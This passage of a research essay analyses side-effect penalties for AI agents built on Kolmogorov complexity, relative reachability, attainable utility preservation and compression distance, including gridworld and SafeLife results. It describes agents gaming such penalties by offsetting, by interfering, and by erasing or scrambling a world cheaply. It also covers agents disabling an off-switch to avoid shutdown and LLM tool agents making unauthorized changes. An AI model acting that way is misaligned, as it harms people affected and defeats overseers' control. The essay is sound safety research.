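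- An index picks w out of the set. It takes log |S| bits, where |S| is the number of worlds in the set.

A model is sufficient if the two parts together are almost as short as the shortest description of w, within an allowance of c bits. The sophistication of w is the size of the smallest sufficient model:

Soph(w|h) = the minimum of K(S|h) over all S that include w and satisfy K(S|h) + log |S| ≤ K(w|h) + c.

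For coin tosses, the natural model is the set of all strings of that length. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) explains that this model is good because it is simple and the resulting description is almost always close to the shortest. For the stirred tea, S is the set of all arrangements of the same amount of milk. A few bits describe S, and the 3.75 million bits are all in the index. A penalty on sophistication alone would therefore let the robot stir tea without anyone having to tell it that the positions of milk drops are unimportant.

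But a penalty on sophistication can't fix any case where K(w|h) was too low. A set that contains only w is always a sufficient model, so sophistication never exceeds K(w|h) by more than a constant. The penalty therefore stays low for the archive and for adding one to every locker code.

The penalty for scrambling becomes even smaller. Let S be the set of all worlds that the generator can make from h, one for each seed. Describing S takes only the generator's code, and the 256-bit seed is now the index, which doesn't count toward the penalty.

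Counting only structure also removes the one penalty that worked as intended. Giving every cell a fresh random byte used to incur a penalty of 8,000 bits. Now S can be the set of all possible worlds, so the penalty is close to zero, and an agent could destroy everything in the record as long as it did so randomly.

Penalizing lost structure, Soph(h|w), is an unpromising way for the designer to prevent this, even though the real world has more structure than 1,000 random bytes. Aaronson and colleagues argue that any short program that uses random numbers, such as their coffee simulation, almost certainly produces an output with low sophistication, however intricate it looks. The program's possible outputs can be sorted into groups whose members have about the same probability. The program and the group's number describe the group in very few bits, and the actual output is almost certainly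 a typical member of its group.

If the history of the world came from simple laws, a simple starting point and a great deal of chance, the argument applies to h too. The index would then contain most of the information about which people exist, what they remember and what they have built, along with the positions of the milk drops. Most people would want an AI to leave these accidents of history alone.

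Sophistication also has technical problems. It can fall from nearly the full length of a string to a constant when the allowance c rises slightly. Minimizing the sum of c and the sophistication over all values of c avoids this jump. Finzi and colleagues also explain that nobody can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain limit, often no more than a few thousand bits.

They propose a version for observers with limited computing time. A model here is a program that assigns probabilities to data and runs within the time limit. The best model for a source of data minimizes the sum of the program's length and the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of that program is the structure, which they call epiplexity, and the average number of bits is the time-bounded entropy. They prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost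 no structure and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy.

Neither number makes a good penalty. Counting structure still penalizes scrambling the world by almost nothing. Counting entropy penalizes scrambling by nearly 8,000 bits, as it should, but again penalizes the tea by 3.75 million. The 8,000 bits also depend on treating the seed as unknown. The agent chose the seed, so if it uses its own knowledge to calculate the penalty, the penalty drops back to 256 bits or less.

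The penalty would work better if it counted only what an observer without the seed could no longer recover. It would then be nearly 8,000 bits for the scrambled cells and almost zero for the stirred tea, because the observer can easily describe milk lying on top of tea. But this version fails if the robot stirs the same cup again. The old arrangement of the milk was random and is now lost, so the harmless second stir gets a penalty of 3.75 million bits.

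### Subtracting the bits that would have arisen anyway

Another repair keeps the noise in the count but subtracts the number of bits expected if the agent did nothing. This cancels the 2,000-bit penalty that an idle agent received for sensor noise in the two lowest bits of each cell. The repair requires a forecast of the world without the agent, but no human values.

It doesn't help with noise that the agent adds. If nobody else would have stirred the tea, the penalty is still the full 3.75 million bits. The penalty for scrambling the cells is still about 256 bits, and the penalty for the archive is as low as before.

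Subtraction also lets the agent offset damage by reducing noise elsewhere. Suppose it freezes the sensors, so that the two lowest bits of every cell stay as they were in h. This saves 2,000 bits in both directions. It can then give new random values to the other six bits of 200 cells. There are about 2^717 ways to choose the cells, and the new values take about 1,195 bits, so the damage adds about 1,900 bits. The total is lower than for doing nothing, even though the agent has destroyed a fifth of the world.

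The agent can also use the noise to do harm. No state of an n-bit part of the world takes much more than n bits to describe. If that part would have changed unpredictably anyway, the expected penalty for inaction is already about n bits, so after the subtraction the agent can put the part into any state it likes with almost no penalty. In a detailed weather record, a hurricane aimed at a city receives no larger a penalty than ordinary random weather. *low impact* describes the same incentive for penalties on the movement of atoms, where an agent that is going to change all the weather anyway might as well choose weather that suits it.

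One response is to count only effects the agent can foresee, which would include the hurricane but not ordinary weather. *Low impact* raises the question of whether the agent could then release a poison as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. Worryingly, a penalty based on description length would be small in this case, because "the same forecast, but everyone's risk of dying this year is one percentage point higher" is a short description, even though it means about 80 million extra deaths.

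### Weighting bits by importance

The last repair gives some bits more weight than others. The designer divides the record into parts, such as people, buildings and drinks, and sets a weight aᵢ for each. The penalty is the sum of aᵢ · K(wᵢ|hᵢ), where hᵢ and wᵢ describe part i before and after. A tiny weight for drinks keeps the penalty for stirring tea small, and a large weight for people makes the penalty for a single death large.

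This leaves the problem of short rules unsolved. If all 8 billion people are in one part, describing the death of everyone still takes fewer bits than describing the death of one person, whatever the part's weight. Scrambling or archiving the whole part also still takes few bits relative to its size.

Dividing the world into smaller parts solves this. If every cell of the 1,000-cell world is its own part, a single seed can no longer describe them all. Each changed byte takes up to 8 bits to describe, so the penalty for scrambling the world is again about 8,000 bits. The penalty for the archive is also large, because nearly every cell has new content and none of the programs can use the rest of the archive.

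The penalty then loses most of its appeal. The fixed code, negligible for one large string, is now counted 1,000 times and can be longer than the 8 bits that describe each cell. The penalty is in effect a weighted count of changed items. Someone has to decide what the items are, and an agent that moves every object slightly to the left changes all of them.

The weights also depend on human values, which the penalty was supposed to do without. Setting them means deciding which variables matter, a question that *low impact* calls value-laden, complicated and fragile. As Armstrong found, compression leaves every bit equally important, so the designer cannot get the weights from it.

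Armstrong concludes from the bucket example that no measure of low impact can work without some part of human preferences, because only those preferences determine whether the robot may kick the bucket. He doesn't think the measure needs all of them, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small impact. This seems plausible for a table of weights, since people who disagree about politics or religion could still agree that a death should get a larger weight than a stirred drink.

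*Low impact* suggests a more modest use for a measure that can't tell good changes from bad ones. It could give human operators a list of all the large effects of a plan, and they would decide which to allow. The list must not miss any large effect, but unweighted bits can't ensure that. They would put the cup of tea near the top of the list and might leave out 1,000 changed locker codes.

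## Describing a change and undoing it

When the robot broke the vase in the room of 1,024 objects, describing the damage took about 10 bits, enough to identify the vase. Describing how to reverse the damage can take even fewer bits. If nothing else in the room is broken, the short program "mark every object as intact" turns the record of the damaged room into the record of the old one. But the program edits only the record and doesn't repair the vase, so K(h|w) doesn't measure the work an agent or a person would have to do to restore the old world.

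There are also changes that take many bits to describe and little work to undo. Suppose movers rearrange 100 pieces of furniture at random, each in one of 1,024 positions. Describing the old arrangement takes about 1,000 bits, but with a photograph of the room they can restore it in an afternoon. (If the record included the photograph, a program could read the old positions from it, and the 1,000 bits would drop to almost nothing.)

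The earlier bound on conditional complexity connects the two quantities in one direction. If the record is detailed enough for a program F to predict the result of every action, and a policy π takes the agent from w back to h in n steps, then

K(h|w) ≤ K(F) + K(π) + K(n) + c.

If a simple policy can undo a change, there is a short description of how to restore the old world, so a large K(h|w) is evidence that no simple policy can restore it. A small K(h|w) is not evidence that the change can be undone, because most short programs don't correspond to anything an agent can do.

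Researchers have tested several side-effect penalties in agents. The best known measure what the agent can still reach or achieve, which is closer to how hard a change is to undo than to how hard it is to describe.

### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* defines the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = the maximum over policies of the expected value of γ^N

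where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can certainly get there in three steps and γ is 0.99, the reachability is about 0.97. If it can never get there, the reachability is 0. With γ = 1, only the probability of ever arriving counts.

The simplest penalty based on this is 1 − R(w; h), the unreachability of the reference state. It has its maximum value after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase can break 99 more without a further penalty. Relative reachability instead looks at every state s in the set S of all states:

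d(w; h) = (1/|S|) · the sum over all s of max(R(h; s) − R(w; s), 0).

This is the average loss of reachability compared with the reference. States that have become easier to reach don't count.

The paper gives an example with two vases and four states. If both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four states. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2. With any number of vases, breaking k of them leaves a fraction 2^(−k) of the states reachable, so the penalty is 1 − 2^(−k). For 100 vases, the penalty compares with the number of bits as follows, where the bit counts leave out fixed code and the number k itself.

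| Vases broken | Relative reachability | History to world, in bits | World to history, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 44 | 0 |
| 50 | almost 1 | 96 | 0 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0 | 0 |

Information distance is the larger of the two bit counts, so it ranks breaking all 100 vases as the smallest change in the table. Relative reachability orders the rows correctly, but once the agent has broken ten vases, breaking the other 90 adds less than 0.001 to the penalty. The measure therefore still has a milder form of the fault it was designed to remove.

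The paper tested the penalties on agents that learned by trial and error in small gridworlds, with results averaged over 20 runs. In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the agent has no reason to touch it. In the Vase environment, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. On a scale from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the best behaviour), an agent without a penalty already scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, so these two tests mainly show whether a penalty creates new problems.

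Relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline scored 0 on Sushi because the agent took the dish off the belt (interference). Discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0 on Vase because the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt (offsetting). Neither behavior occurred with the stepwise inaction baseline. Offsetting also did not occur with the inaction baseline when γ = 1, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so carries no penalty for the agent to cancel.

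For each penalty and environment, the experimenters chose the weight that scored best on a performance measure the agents couldn't see. A designer could choose the weight this way only if they already knew which side effects to look for.

### The box gridworld in bits

The third environment was the gridworld with a box in the agent's way, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Agents scored 0 without a penalty and with the unreachability penalty. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1 with every baseline. The layout is small enough to work out what information distance would do. In the diagram, A is the agent, B is the box, G is the goal, dots are open squares and everything else is wall.

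```
. A
. B . .
  . . .
    . G
```

The agent can push the box but not pull it. It can walk straight down, which pushes the box into the corner below and reaches the goal in 5 moves. Or it can go around to the left and push the box to the right, which takes 7 moves. The goal is worth 50 points and each move subtracts 1, so the corner route earns 45 points and the careful route earns 43.

A state consists of the agent's square and the box's square. From the start, the agent can reach 60 states. After it pushes the box to the right, it can still reach 47, including states where the box is back where it began. After it pushes the box into the corner, the box can never move again, so only the agent's position can change, which leaves 10 states. If S is the set of those 60 states, relative reachability with γ = 1 is 13/60, or about 0.22, for the push to the right and 50/60, or about 0.83, for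 the push into the corner. If the agent receives this penalty once, right after the push, any weight above about 3.2 makes the careful route better.

The unreachability penalty gives both pushes the maximum value of 1. Even if the agent pushes the box back from the right, it ends up on the wrong side of the box and can't return to its own starting square.

The string for each state contains the layout, the agent's square and the box's square. Both routes end with the agent on the goal, so the final strings differ only in the box's position, which is one square below or to the right of where it started. Naming one of four directions takes 2 bits, and describing the way back also takes 2 bits.

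| Outcome | History to world | World to history | States lost, out of 60 | Relative reachability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box one square to the right | 2 | 2 | 13 | 0.22 |
| Box in the corner | 2 | 2 | 50 | 0.83 |

These bit counts leave out fixed code and the agent's new position, which are the same for both outcomes. Information distance therefore can't distinguish the outcomes, except through arbitrary differences that depend on the choice of universal computer. The corner route keeps its 2-point advantage at every λ, so the agent wedges the box in the corner.

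Adding the list of reachable states to each record would not fix this. The list has 47 entries after one push and 10 after the other, but a short program can compute it from the layout, so the conditional complexity changes by at most a constant. The record already contains the information about what the agent can undo, but K gives it no weight.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states in relative reachability with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total future reward it could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

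the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

divided by a scaling factor, such as the total value of doing nothing. Breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with every goal that needs the equipment, so it changes many of the Q-values at once. The designer hopes that an agent which keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will also keep its ability to pursue the right one.

A stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Turner and colleagues tested it in five gridworlds, where an agent received 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 for causing a side effect, though it couldn't see the deduction. In one gridworld the agent can wedge a crate in a corner, and in another it can bump into a person. In a third, Correction, it can disable its off-switch to avoid a shutdown. The last two test offsetting and interference. With 30 random auxiliary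 functions and a perfect model of the environment, AUP achieved the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability failed Correction and the offsetting test.

Most of that difference comes from other design choices. The version of relative reachability in the comparison used an inaction baseline and penalized only decreases. AUP also failed the offsetting test when it used the inaction baseline, and it failed Correction when it penalized only decreases. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized absolute differences. They claim that AUP has the advantage of needing only a few learned Q-functions, whereas relative reachability compares every pair of states. In the crate gridworld, five random functions were enough.

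Both measures depend on what the agent can do. A robot that could mend any vase perfectly would receive a small penalty for breaking one, or none with γ = 1, even though the owner can't mend it and the robot has no obligation to. Similarly, an agent that can rebuild the previous section's archived city from its archive has kept the old city reachable, so these penalties could permit archiving it too.

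### Saving a vase and breaking one

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, objects to any penalty that measures a symmetric distance from the default outcome. Such a penalty is the same for breaking a vase as for preventing a vase from breaking, because both cases compare a world with an intact vase to a world with a broken one, and a symmetric distance ignores which of the two is the default. Krakovna attributes offsetting to this symmetry. *Worrying about the Vase*, a post about a different kind of penalty, lists this objection among the problems with measuring impact as a distance between states.

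Information distance inherits the objection completely, as do its symmetric variants, the sum and the normalised distance.

Separating the two directions and weighting lost bits more heavily than new ones makes matters worse here, though it seemed a natural improvement earlier. Suppose the record tracks 200 fragments of a broken vase, which take about 2,000 bits to place, while an intact vase takes about 10. If the agent breaks a vase that would have survived, the world gains about 2,000 bits and loses about 10. If it saves a vase that would have broken, the world gains about 10 bits and loses about 2,000, because nobody can tell from the intact vase where the fragments would have landed. With a weight of 1 for new bits and 3 for lost ones, the penalty is about 2,030 for breaking the vase and 6,010 for saving it. K(w|h) alone ranks the two acts correctly, but it also gives an erased world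 almost no penalty.

Relative reachability avoids the objection because it counts only decreases in reachability. In the two-vase example, breaking a vase has a penalty of 1/2. Saving one has a penalty of 0, since the agent can still reach everything it could have reached from the reference, and more.

AUP uses absolute differences, so the objection applies to it as well. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that a closely related quantity, the average difference in attainable value over a distribution of reward functions, is a metric and therefore symmetric. Turner and colleagues accepted this symmetry so that the penalty would discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that avoids being shut down can achieve more than it otherwise could, so a penalty on decreases alone gives it no reason to accept the shutdown. *Penalizing side effects using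 stepwise relative reachability* found that, with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for decreases disabled the switch under both measures, while agents penalized for absolute differences left it alone.

A stepwise baseline removes the incentive to break the rescued vase, but the agent still gets the same penalty for rescuing a vase as for breaking one. An agent that gets no reward for the rescue would therefore let the vase fall.

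Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, study distance-impact penalties, which are the closest of the tested penalties to information distance. They take a measure of distance between states and build from it a penalty whose size depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. One can get this property by charging the agent for every increase in the distance and refunding every decrease. If d₀ = 0 is the distance at the start and d_T the distance at the end, the total without discounting is

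(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (d_T − d_(T−1)) = d_T.

Griffin and colleagues report that their penalties prevented side effects in a range of gridworlds while letting the agents finish their tasks. In principle, information distance could replace d. The agent could then move furniture out of the way and put it back without a penalty, which is sensible. But if the reference were a world in which the vase breaks, the agent could also cancel the penalty for rescuing the vase by breaking it afterward.

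### SafeLife

Gridworlds with a few dozen states leave out most of what makes side effects hard to measure, including noise. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through a 26 × 26 grid and earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Nearby green patterns do not affect its reward, and many are so fragile that one careless step destroys them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing random yellow cells.

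Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by continuing to run the level after the agent's episode ends, and by running a copy in which the agent never acted. They average each run over 1,000 states and measure how far the cells in one average would have to move to match the other. The averaging is a form of coarse-graining that removes most of the noise. The method compares two distributions, much as Armstrong's penalty compares two forecasts.

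One type of level clearly shows the difference between describing a change and undoing it. To reach the exit, the agent has to walk through either a fragile green pattern or a chaotic yellow one. The yellow pattern soon closes up behind the agent without a trace, but the green pattern never recovers. A penalty of K(w|h) on the exact final state would work badly here because the yellow region would add many unpredictable bits whichever way the agent went, while a disturbed green cell would add only about 9 bits for its location.

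Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from the starting state. In still levels, the penalty made the agents somewhat safer and less effective. On the task of creating patterns, raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21 and the share of the task completed from 0.48 to 0.42. At λ = 2, the share completed was only 0.27.

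In levels with spawners, the penalty caused interference. In the pattern-removal task, a λ of 0.5 raised the disturbance to the yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agents destroyed new yellow cells to return the grid to its starting state. In the task of walking to the exit, a λ of only 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without making the agents any safer.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward function. They let an agent explore at random, trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no side-effect penalty, and with a penalty on the distance from the starting state.

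| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | Starting-state penalty, relative to AUP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create patterns, easy | 28% | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns, easy | About 75% | About the same | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

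The starting-state penalty did best on side effects in two of the three still tasks. Comparing states directly works well in a world where nothing else moves, but it also restricts harmless acts such as moving a crate and later returning it. AUP penalizes such acts only lightly. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from one state to another and back with certainty, in k steps each way, the value of any reward function between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). At the γ of 0.97 used in SafeLife, a change the agent can undo in 5 steps shifts the value by at most 4.7, whereas an irreversible one can shift it by up to 33. Information distance has no such bound, since a moved crate and a smashed one can take equally few bits to describe.

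Turner and colleagues mostly evaluated the agents in the same eight environments they had trained them in, and side effects tended to rise with the number of environments. Performance got worse with four or eight auxiliary functions, which surprised them because more functions had helped in the small gridworlds. When the penalty's weight was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

Noise also makes exact reachability hard to use. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that in a random environment nearly every state the agent visits is unique, so it can hardly ever return to exactly the same one. An appendix to the relative-reachability paper suggests giving partial credit for reaching similar states. If the agent can get within a distance δ of a target, the target's reachability counts as e^(−δ).

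Information distance would be a poor choice for δ. The 2,000 bits of sensor noise from an earlier example would make every state count as unreachable, since e^(−2,000) is practically zero. Normalised distance can make states seem too reachable. In the room of 1,024 objects, whose record takes about 10,000 bits, breaking the vase puts the room at a distance of only about 0.001 from its original state. This gives a credit of 0.999, so the intact vase would count as almost fully reachable after the robot has smashed it.

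### Side effects of language-model agents

Between these experiments and 2025, some work turned to learned measures. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that could transfer to other tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* rewarded an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, but found that this reward could again encourage interference.

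By 2026, much of the research on side effects concerned language models that use tools such as email and databases. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 such models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the agent did something unauthorized, such as changing the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions. The vase problem persists in current systems, since 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorized change.

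The remedies usually target a harm specified in advance. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents grant each other favours, some of which can damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on damaging favours reduced the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the rate of favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the gain came from agents helping less. The trade-off was extreme in *RLVP* (2026), where agents trained with a penalty but no reward for the outcome never completed the task.

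General measures of impact seem rare in this work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP and keeps its absolute differences. Reversibility is also still used as a rule for single actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a system that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Such a rule can treat a moved calendar entry differently from an email to the wrong person. Describing the mailbox without the email takes only a few bits, but the agent can't make the recipient forget the message.

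## Uncomputability and approximation by compressors

The agents in those experiments could calculate their penalties or learn to estimate them. An agent with the penalty K(w|h) would have to use an estimate, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Errors in the estimate would then affect which plans the agent chose.

### Why no program computes K

The proof resembles the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest positive whole number that takes at least twenty words to name" names that number in thirteen words.

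Suppose a program could compute K(x) for every string x, and that this program and a simple search loop together take 10,000 bits. The loop goes through all strings, shortest first, and prints the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs shorter than a million bits. Specifying the number one million takes about 30 more bits, so a program of about 10,030 bits prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no program computes K.

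A longer program for K would fail in the same way. If the program and its search loop take c bits together, the contradiction follows once n exceeds c + log n + 2 log log n + 1. K(w|h) is also uncomputable for a fixed history h. Every program then receives h as input that doesn't count toward its length, and searching for the first w with K(w|h) of at least n leads to the same contradiction.

*The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) uses this search to prove the stronger result that no procedure can produce correct lower bounds on K that grow without limit. Suppose a procedure of 10,000 bits could certify that some string has a complexity of at least 20,000. A program could run the procedure until it first certified such a string, then print that string. The program would need little more than 10,000 bits, which contradicts the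 certified bound. A correct procedure of this size therefore never certifies a complexity of 20,000 or more, although nearly all strings much longer than 20,000 bits are that complex.

A designer can prove that a plan's penalty is small by presenting a short program that turns h into w, but nobody can prove that a destructive plan's penalty exceeds a certain fixed limit.

### Approaching K from above

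A computer can still approach K(w|h) from above. It gives h to every program of up to t bits, runs each for t steps, and records the length of the shortest one that has printed w as its estimate. Then it raises t and repeats. The estimates never rise, and they eventually reach K(w|h). But the computer can't determine when they have reached it, because a shorter program that is still running may print w later.

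If an agent scrambles the 1,000-cell world with a 256-bit seed, the estimate soon settles near 8,000 bits, the length of a program that lists every byte. It stays there, with no sign of a coming drop, while the computer works through the roughly 10^77 possible seeds, and then falls to about 256 bits plus the length of the generator's code.

The same method works for information distance, since the larger of two falling estimates also falls. It fails for the normalised distance, which divides one falling estimate by another. The ratio falls when the numerator drops but rises when the denominator does. Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2009), in *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance*, proved that no procedure can approach the normalised distance with estimates that only fall, or with estimates that only rise.

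Bauwens and Blinnikov give short proofs of both halves. The proof for falling estimates uses the distance from a string x to itself, which is K(x|x)/K(x). The numerator is a small constant, so falling estimates of this ratio would give growing lower bounds on K(x), which the Berry argument rules out.

If the estimates rise toward the true distance, we can fix a length n and search for the first pair of n-bit strings whose estimate reaches 1/2. The search must succeed, because two independent random strings are about 1 apart. A short program can therefore find both strings from n alone. Since n is the length of either string, each string is easy to compute from the other, and for large n the true distance between them is close to 0.

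The estimates can't even come near the true value. Bauwens and Blinnikov show that for any error ε below 1/2, no procedure of either kind stays within ε for all pairs of strings. Guessing 1/2 every time already achieves an error of about 1/2. (The 2009 paper claimed that rising estimates fail even when an error of exactly 1/2 is allowed, which can't be right on a machine where the distance stays between 0 and 1, because the constant guess succeeds there. Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2010), in *Normalized Information Distance is Not Semicomputable*, dropped the numerical bounds.)

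A computer can still divide its current estimates, and the ratio converges if the calculation keeps running, but it may rise and fall many times first. Bauwens and Blinnikov prove that for some pairs of n-bit strings the number of reversals must grow at least in proportion to n/log n. A designer who stops the calculation early therefore doesn't know whether the normalised penalty is too high or too low.

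### Normalised compression distance

Cilibrasi and Vitányi, in *Clustering by Compression* (2005), replace the shortest program with the output of an ordinary file compressor. Let C(x) be the size of file x after compression, and C(xy) the size after compressing x and y joined end to end. The normalised compression distance is

NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

The numerator comes from the chain rule. K(x,y) − K(x) is approximately K(y|x), and K(x,y) − K(y) is approximately K(x|y), so subtracting the smaller of K(x) and K(y) from K(x,y) gives approximately the larger conditional complexity, which is the information distance.

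*Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification* (Cebrián Ramos, 2007) works through a small case by comparing the string "drdobbs" with itself. Its toy compressor reads from left to right and describes each stretch of letters by two digits, one for how far back an earlier copy starts and one for the length of the copy. A letter with no earlier copy also takes two digits. The code doesn't store the new letters, so it is useful only for counting. Nothing longer than one letter repeats within "drdobbs", so the string takes seven pairs, or 14 digits.

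Now the compressor reads "drdobbsdrdobbs". If it can look back over seven letters, the second half takes one pair, "go back 7, copy 7". The total is then 16 digits, and the distance between "drdobbs" and itself is (16 − 14)/14, or about 0.14. If it can look back over only six letters, the copy it needs starts one place too far back. The second half then takes 14 digits, as the first did, and the distance is (28 − 14)/14 = 1.

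The compressor gzip has this limitation at a larger scale, since it only finds matches within the previous 32 kilobytes. If x is 100 kilobytes of random data, gzip can't shorten it, so C(x) is about 100 kilobytes. When gzip reaches the second copy in xx, the matching data are 100 kilobytes back, which is out of range. So C(xx) is about 200 kilobytes, and the distance between x and itself is about 1, the same as for two unrelated files.

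### Identical files that look different

Cilibrasi and Vitányi prove that their distance behaves like a metric if the compressor is "normal", which requires, among other conditions, that C(xx) equal C(x) up to a logarithmic term. They expected any reasonable compressor to detect an exact repetition. *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (2005) reported that several well-known compressors fail to detect it once the files exceed their window sizes. Cebrián Ramos gives a full account in his thesis, with measurements on a standard collection of test files.

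Black ran into the problem independently in *Clustering with Compression for the Historian*. He was comparing descriptions of criminal cases from Ecuador's national archive, sorted by decade, and found that the measured distance between his longest file and itself was almost the maximum possible.

| Compressor | Limit | A file and its copy, within the limit | Beyond the limit | Black's 231-kilobyte text and its copy |
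| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gzip | 32-kilobyte window | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.975 |
| bzip2 | 900-kilobyte block | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.9 | 0.288 |
| PPMZ | None | About 0.1 at most | – | – |
| lzma | Very large dictionary | – | – | 0.002 |

With gzip's method, Black's text for 1781–1790 was slightly closer to the texts for three other decades than to itself.

bzip2 has trouble even with small files because it works differently. It sorts all the rotations of a block, which puts each letter of a doubled file next to its twin, and then encodes the result. The twin takes very little space, about one bit, but those bits add up over the whole file.

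Borbely (2015), in *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware*, repeated the test on files of up to 51 megabytes. All four compressors in the table failed because the gap between C(xx) and C(x) grew much faster than a logarithm. For lzma, the gap jumped at around 8 megabytes. Borbely then used the distance to sort Android malware into four families, with one reference file for each. lzma got 59.7% right and bzip2 got 29.8%, which is little better than guessing. With reference files smaller than 200 kilobytes, lzma reached 82.5% and bzip2 reached 75.4%.

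People still use the measure; *Context Steering* (2025) applies it to text and audio. Someone sorting files can choose small ones, check the results and switch compressors, but a penalty has to work on a very large record of the world.

### Which way the error runs

A penalty doesn't need the whole ratio. The natural stand-in for K(w|h) is the extra space that w takes up after h,

C(w|h) = C(hw) − C(h).

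If the compressor reads strictly in order and never revises what it has written, this number can't be much too small. The compressed form of hw then begins with the compressed form of h. A program that receives h can run the compressor over it, which brings the decompressor to the point where w begins. The remaining C(hw) − C(h) bits are enough to produce w. So

K(w|h) ≤ C(hw) − C(h) + c,

up to a logarithmic term, where c covers the compressor and decompressor. gzip nearly qualifies, although it chooses its codes block by block, so adding w can alter the last block of h.

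A compressor therefore overestimates the penalty, and the overestimate can be largest for plans that leave things alone. If it were the same for every plan, it would be safe, since the agent's ranking of plans would stay the same apart from the position of standing still.

Suppose h is 100 kilobytes of random data and the penalty uses gzip. If the agent changes nothing, w is identical to h, but gzip can't refer back far enough to use the earlier copy, so the penalty is about 800,000 bits. If the agent sets every byte to zero, gzip can describe w as a long run of copies. Each copy covers at most 258 bytes, so gzip needs about 390 very short instructions, on the order of 1,000 bits in total. The true K(w|h) is close to zero for both plans. The gzip penalty satisfies the inequality in both cases, but it gives the agent a strong reason to erase everything.

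One can instead estimate information distance by compressing the files in both orders and taking the larger result. This raises the penalty for erasing to about 800,000 bits, which only matches the other plan's penalty.

A compressor with a longer memory fixes this example. So does cutting both files into chunks and interleaving them, which Borbely tested. Interleaving suits a world record well because h and w have the same layout, so the two versions of each chunk end up side by side. On the large malware files, it raised bzip2's accuracy from 30% to 46% but lowered gzip's from 33% to 19% or less at most chunk sizes. To keep the guarantee that the penalty is never too low, the designer should count only the bits that an in-order compressor uses for the chunks of w, since a program with h can fill in the chunks of h.

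### Where the guarantee fails

A block-sorting compressor such as bzip2 offers no such guarantee. It rearranges h and w together before writing any output, so the compressed form of h is not the beginning of the compressed form of hw. Suppose w takes up 300 bits of the joint file, but including w lets the compressor store h in 200 fewer bits than it would use for h alone. Then C(hw) − C(h) is 100 bits, although the shortest program that produces w from h may be at least 300 bits long.

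Normalising also removes the guarantee, even with an in-order compressor, because the denominator has an error of its own. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008), a survey, states that a better compressor brings the compression distance closer to the ideal one. Cilibrasi and Vitányi are more careful. They note that every term can improve while the ratio gets worse, though they didn't notice this happening in their experiments. Invented figures show how it could happen:

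| | x alone | y alone | x and y together | Normalised distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest programs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.50 |
| Weak compressor | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0.50 |
| Better compressor | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,200 | 0.83 |

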